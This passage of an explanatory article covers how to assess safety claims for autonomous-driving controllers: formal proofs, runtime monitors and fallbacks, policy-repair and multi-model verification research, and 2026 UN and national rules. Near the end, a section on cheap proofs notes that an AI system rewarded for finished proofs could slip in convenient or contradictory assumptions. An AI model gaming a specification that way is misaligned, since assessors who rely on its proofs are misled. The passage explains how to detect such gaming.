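The permitted changes can include changes to the rule itself. In its patent, SRI International describes a trust score, which measures how well a model satisfies its rules, and a threshold that the operator can adjust during the process. The operator can also let the car break a rule temporarily, for example by exceeding the speed limit to pass a slow vehicle. Both options have legitimate uses, but the assessor should ask for the threshold and exceptions from before the first check as well as the final ones.

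Assumptions about other traffic are easy to overlook. One of SRI International's example rules is that a car doesn't leave the road or hit other cars if those cars keep a constant heading and speed, so the rule doesn't cover a truck that brakes. That condition is written in the rule, but in ReachECO's cruise-control benchmark the same assumption is in the equations of motion, where an assessor who reads only the formula would miss it.

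### Four kinds of result

The answers also tell the assessor what kind of result the developer has.

| Kind of result | Example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on samples | a planner stays on the road in 93.6 percent of test scenes | the rate for rare or new scenes |
| Statistical bound | 299 drives without a failure show 99 percent reliability with 95 percent confidence | conditions may differ from those in the test |
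| Proof about an abstraction | the lane-change chain satisfies its three-step rule with probability 0.9983 | the states may be too coarse or the probabilities wrong |
| Proof about the closed loop | a repaired cruise controller never crashes | the model of the car, the traffic or the sensors |

The proofs cover more cases than the tests, but they aren't always better evidence about driving on a real road. Tests on real roads include conditions that the engineer forgot to model. A bound from 100,000 varied drives in traffic may well be more informative than a proof that assumes the car ahead never brakes.

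An assessor can use a closed-loop proof to bound the probability of a crash on the road. The proof rules out a crash whenever its assumptions hold, so a crash is at most as likely as a failed assumption. Suppose the proof assumes that the car can always brake at 5 m/s², and one drive in 200 includes a stretch too slippery for that. The probability of a crash is then at most 0.5 percent per drive. It is likely much lower, because the car rarely has to brake hard on that stretch, but the proof doesn't establish this.

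### Monitors, shields and fallback controllers

Engineers can have the car react when one of the proof's assumptions fails. A runtime monitor could compare the braking that the software commands with how quickly the car actually slows down. If the car slows by only 3 m/s every second under full braking, less than the proof assumes, the monitor reports that the proof no longer applies. A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the car carries them out. A fallback controller takes over, for instance to bring the car to a stop.

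A proof can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a developer wants to show that a car crashes in fewer than one in 100,000 drives. If the proof covers every drive in which its assumptions hold, the developer only needs to show that the assumptions fail in fewer than one in 1,000 drives and that the monitor and fallback together prevent a crash in at least 99 percent of those cases. It would be enough for the assumptions to hold in all of 2,995 test drives and for the monitor and fallback to prevent a crash in all of 299 staged failures. Each result has 95 percent confidence, so together they have at least 90 percent. Without the proof, showing the same crash rate at 90 percent confidence would take about 230,000 drives without a crash. The reduction depends on the staged failures resembling those on real roads.

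SRI International argued against such wrappers partly because of their runtime overhead and delays. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020), the learned network took 0.0003 seconds on average to choose an action, while the safety controller needed 0.39 seconds to solve its optimisation problem. The car needs a new action every 0.03 seconds, so the safety controller took 13 times as long as it had. A simulator can pause during the calculation, but a real car moving at the target speed of 8 m/s would travel about three metres.

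Some monitors are faster. Zhou and colleagues' safety controller searches for a safe sequence of actions while the car drives, but a monitor that only compares the gap with w²/(2b), the braking distance at closing speed w and deceleration b, needs a few arithmetic operations. SRI International's objection about computation therefore applies mainly to wrappers that search during the drive, and much less to those that evaluate a formula prepared in advance.

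The objection about safety margins is harder to avoid. The fallback has to take over while it can still prevent a crash. If it brakes more gently than the main controller, it has to start at a larger gap. If the monitor and the planner rely on the same camera network, they also miss the same pedestrians.

### Learning from takeovers

SRI International also warned that a wrapper can introduce hysteresis, meaning that the car's behaviour depends on which controller was active before. Zhou and colleagues describe a related problem in which a car switches back and forth between its two controllers and weaves in its lane. They train the network on the takeovers so that it needs fewer of them.

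At each step, their program simulates the network's next few decisions. If the simulated drive breaks the rule, the safety controller checks whether any safe sequence of actions begins with the network's chosen action. If none does, it substitutes an action from a safe sequence.

The simplest repair trains the network on drives that include these takeovers, lets it drive again, and repeats until no takeovers occur. But the network also learns the safety controller's poorer driving. Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a second repair, which shifts the safe drives as close to the original network's behavior as the rule allows and then trains the network on the shifted drives. This second repair requires access to the network's weights but not to its original training data.

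They first tried both repairs on the mountain car, with a rule that limits its speed at the top. The original network took 83.8 steps on average and broke the rule. The simple repair raised the average to 89.3 steps, and the second repair raised it to 84.9. With the second repair, the car obeyed the rule in every run without a takeover.

The driving test used a roundabout without other traffic in the CARLA simulator. The researchers placed a frictionless patch on the road so that the car skidded out of its lane. The rule required the car to return within five seconds.

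| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no skid | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m | 11.9 s |
| Original | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 12.6 s |
| Original with safety controller | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 13.6 s |
| Simple repair | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 13.2 s |
| Second repair | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 12.4 s |

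With the original network, the car stayed outside the lane after the skid. The safety controller brought the car back but let it slow almost to walking pace, which could cause a rear-end collision in traffic. The second repair returned the car to its lane without slowing it as much.

When the researchers removed the slippery patch, the car with the simple repair briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane. It had apparently learned to steer inwards at that place whether or not it was skidding. The car with the second repair stayed in its lane. But the patch was in the same place during both the repair and the test, so the experiment doesn't show that either network can handle a slippery patch elsewhere.

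Zhou and colleagues also calculate how much performance takeovers can cost. A drive has H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of takeovers in at least one, two and three states. The extra cost is then at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃(H − 1)H/2

The published limit on the extra cost grows with the square of the drive's length, but a simpler argument gives a much lower one. A drive without a takeover is identical to the original network's drive, so extra costs arise only in the share ε₁ of drives that have a takeover. These costs can't exceed H per drive, so the average extra cost is at most ε₁H. With H = 100 and all three probabilities at 0.1, this limit is 10, while the published formula gives 515, which is more than any drive could cost.

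The repaired network is not proven safe. In the driving test, the program accepted a network as safe once ten sampled drives contained no takeovers. Even with a single set of ten drives chosen in advance, that result would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with takeovers in up to 26 percent of drives. A developer should therefore keep the safety controller running after the repair. It takes over less often, but each takeover still requires the slow calculation.

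### Keeping several models of the road

A safety controller predicts the car's movements with a model that may be wrong. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) lets the car keep several models at once. Each comes with control rules and a proof that the rules are safe if the model is accurate. The theorem prover KeYmaera X turns each proof into two monitors. One checks whether an action obeys the control rules, and the other checks whether the car's last movement fits the model.

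At every step, the program discards the models that don't fit the last movement. It then permits only actions that are safe in all the remaining models, and the learning algorithm chooses among those actions. Fulton and Platzer prove that the car stays safe, even during training, if one of the original models is accurate and some action is always safe in every remaining model.

For example, suppose the car is closing on another at 10 m/s and has two models of its own braking, one with a maximum of 4 m/s² and the other 5 m/s². It must be safe under both, so it has to brake when the gap is 12.5 metres. If it brakes hard earlier in the drive and slows by 5 m/s in a second, the program discards the 4 m/s² model, and the car can then wait until the gap is 10 metres. One version of the program gives priority to safe actions that distinguish between models, so that the car doesn't have to keep braking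 earlier than necessary.

Fulton and Platzer tested this on a cruise controller with an unknown acceleration error that changed between training episodes but stayed constant within each one. Over 1,000 episodes, the car never broke the safety rule and avoided 204 more crashes than with an earlier single-model method. They also simulated a car that crosses an intersection where there is another car, then meets a pedestrian who may step into a crosswalk. In that simulation, the program restores the full set of models for each part of the task.

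The guarantee fails if none of the models is accurate. If the road in the example is so icy that the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the car starts braking 12.5 metres from the other car and hits it at 5 m/s. The program can discard both models only once the car brakes, when it is too late to avoid the crash.

The published algorithm also has no fallback for this case. It permits every action that is safe in all remaining models, so once it has ruled out every model, it permits any action at all. The theorem excludes this by assuming an accurate model, but an engineer has to add a fallback before using the algorithm on a road.

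A change in conditions can cause a similar problem. If the car discards the weak-braking model on a dry road and then reaches a wet one, it no longer has the model it needs. The engineer could restore the full set whenever the road surface may have changed, but the car would then drive more cautiously.

For the experiments, Fulton and Platzer translated the monitors by hand from generated C code into Python, so a translation error could have made the program that ran differ from the one that was verified. They chose Python for convenience and note that a verified compiler exists for such models. For a car on the road, an assessor should insist on that compiler or equivalent evidence that the translation is correct.

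### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

The condition that one of the models must be accurate is also central to a wider dispute about formal guarantees for AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, argues for such guarantees and proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. TML has the same structure on a small scale, with a Markov chain as the world model and PRISM as the verifier.

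Sanjit Seshia, who co-wrote that paper, earlier wrote *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* with Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry. They list modelling the environment and writing specifications among the main unsolved problems. They suggest monitoring the assumptions about the environment while the system runs, and specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead of trying to define a pedestrian in pixels.

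Andrew Dickson replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols, and that its guarantee for the physical world is only as good as the model and measurements behind it. Engineers have good models of simple mechanisms but only rough ones of people and other complex systems, so Dickson doubts that anyone will obtain strong guarantees for the situations that matter most. Fulton and Platzer, who favour proofs, acknowledge that a safety guarantee always refers to a model, and they see this as a reason to use models that engineers can read.

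One answer to Dickson is that a model doesn't have to predict the world exactly. The RSS proof covers every way the car ahead might drive within its braking limit, and the engineer can choose a cautious limit. In the earlier example, the required gap was 65.4 metres even for a car ahead that could stop instantly, which is inconvenient but possible on an empty motorway.

This works less well for pedestrians. Imagine someone standing one metre from the car's path who could start running into it at 3 m/s at any moment, and would reach it in a third of a second. The car needs 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s². To be safe whenever the person starts, it must be able to stop within the distance that it would otherwise cover in that third of a second:

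0.2v + v²/16 ≤ v/3

This limits its speed v to about 2.1 m/s, or 8 km/h. With a reaction time of half a second, no speed would be low enough. A safety proof for a car that has to pass people on the pavement at normal speed must therefore assume that they won't suddenly run into the road. The proof can't establish this assumption, which is sometimes false.

So Dickson's criticism applies much more strongly to a busy street than to following another car on a motorway. Even on the street, a proof can rule out faults in the car's own reactions, as long as the developer states the assumption about pedestrians and has evidence for how often that assumption fails.

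Wing also argues that a claim about a learned model must specify which data it covers. Ordinary verification aims for a proof that covers every permitted input, but nobody expects a learned model to work for all data. To avoid circular reasoning, Wing suggests starting with a description of the data simple enough for people to check by hand, then refining it step by step. In driving, that could mean starting with one road in daylight and adding other conditions only after checking them.

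### What cheap proofs change

AI systems can now easily write long formal proofs, and a small program can check each step, so redoing a proof after each software change takes much less work. Fulton and Platzer had to write a procedure for each kind of change, such as adding a disturbance to the equations of motion or letting a stationary obstacle move. Each procedure updates the model, the controller and the proof together. An AI system that writes proofs could also handle changes that have no such procedure.

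It may also find shorter arguments, such as the induction in the RSS proof, which needs no search through grid cells. But an induction requires a condition that every permitted action preserves, and a large driving network may not have one simple enough to use.

The assessor doesn't need to trust the AI system that wrote the proof, because the checker will reject an invalid step, but does need to read what the theorem states. An AI system rewarded for finished proofs could add convenient assumptions, for instance that the car ahead never brakes. Contradictory assumptions, such as a gap that is both above 50 metres and below 40 metres, are even worse because they make the theorem valid whatever the controller does. Asking for a realistic example drive that satisfies all the assumptions would expose the contradiction.

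As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work behind a guarantee will go into measuring its assumptions, because estimating how often the road is icy or how often a camera misses a pedestrian will still take just as many drives.

### What regulators require

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules exist both as a UN Regulation, which binds the countries that apply it, and as a template that countries such as the United States and China can write into their own laws. The Regulation isn't in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July that the Regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

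Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. They do this with a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence should include simulation, track tests and tests on real roads. Authorities review the safety case and audit the manufacturer's choice of scenarios.

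According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN rules for automated vehicles rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single performance threshold. Siddartha Khastgir, quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), calls the approach technology neutral.

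The requirements in these summaries don't include formal proof, and neither does the list of the draft's contents in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). A manufacturer could presumably use a proof as evidence in a safety case, but the summaries don't mention any special credit for one.

The main national and regional rules also focus on the level of safety:

- The European Union requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios during its lifetime.
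- In Great Britain, the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) invited comments on draft principles for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use public roads. CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* counts ten of them and gives 9 September 2026 as the closing date. The standard is again a careful and competent human driver.
- The United States had no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems as of May 2026. In July, NHTSA asked for comments on voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on verification, as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

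Two industry standards call for safety arguments, and neither is built around formal proof. UL 4600, which covers autonomous products, is built around a safety case, and ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, calls for a reasoned argument that the AI system is safe enough.

Proving that a model satisfies a formula can't by itself show that a car is as safe as a careful and competent driver. The UK government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* groups the behaviour of such a driver into five themes. Temporal logic can express part of one theme, obeying traffic rules, but another, anticipating hazards, is much harder to write as a formula.

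In a safety case, a proof supports one claim among many. Suppose the claim is that the car never hits the vehicle ahead on a motorway. The proof might assume that the car can brake at 5 m/s², that its distance estimate is off by at most one metre, and that the vehicle ahead brakes no harder than 8 m/s². The manufacturer needs brake tests, sensor tests and traffic data to support these assumptions, as well as evidence that the controller in the car is the one the proof covers.

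The UN rules also require manufacturers to monitor their cars in service and report significant safety events. A manufacturer that has a proof about its controller could record every time one of the proof's assumptions fails, even if nothing else goes wrong. If the safety case allows one such failure in 1,000 drives, a fleet that makes 10,000 drives a day should record about ten a day. If it records 50, the manufacturer can correct the safety case, and if necessary the controller, without waiting for a crash.
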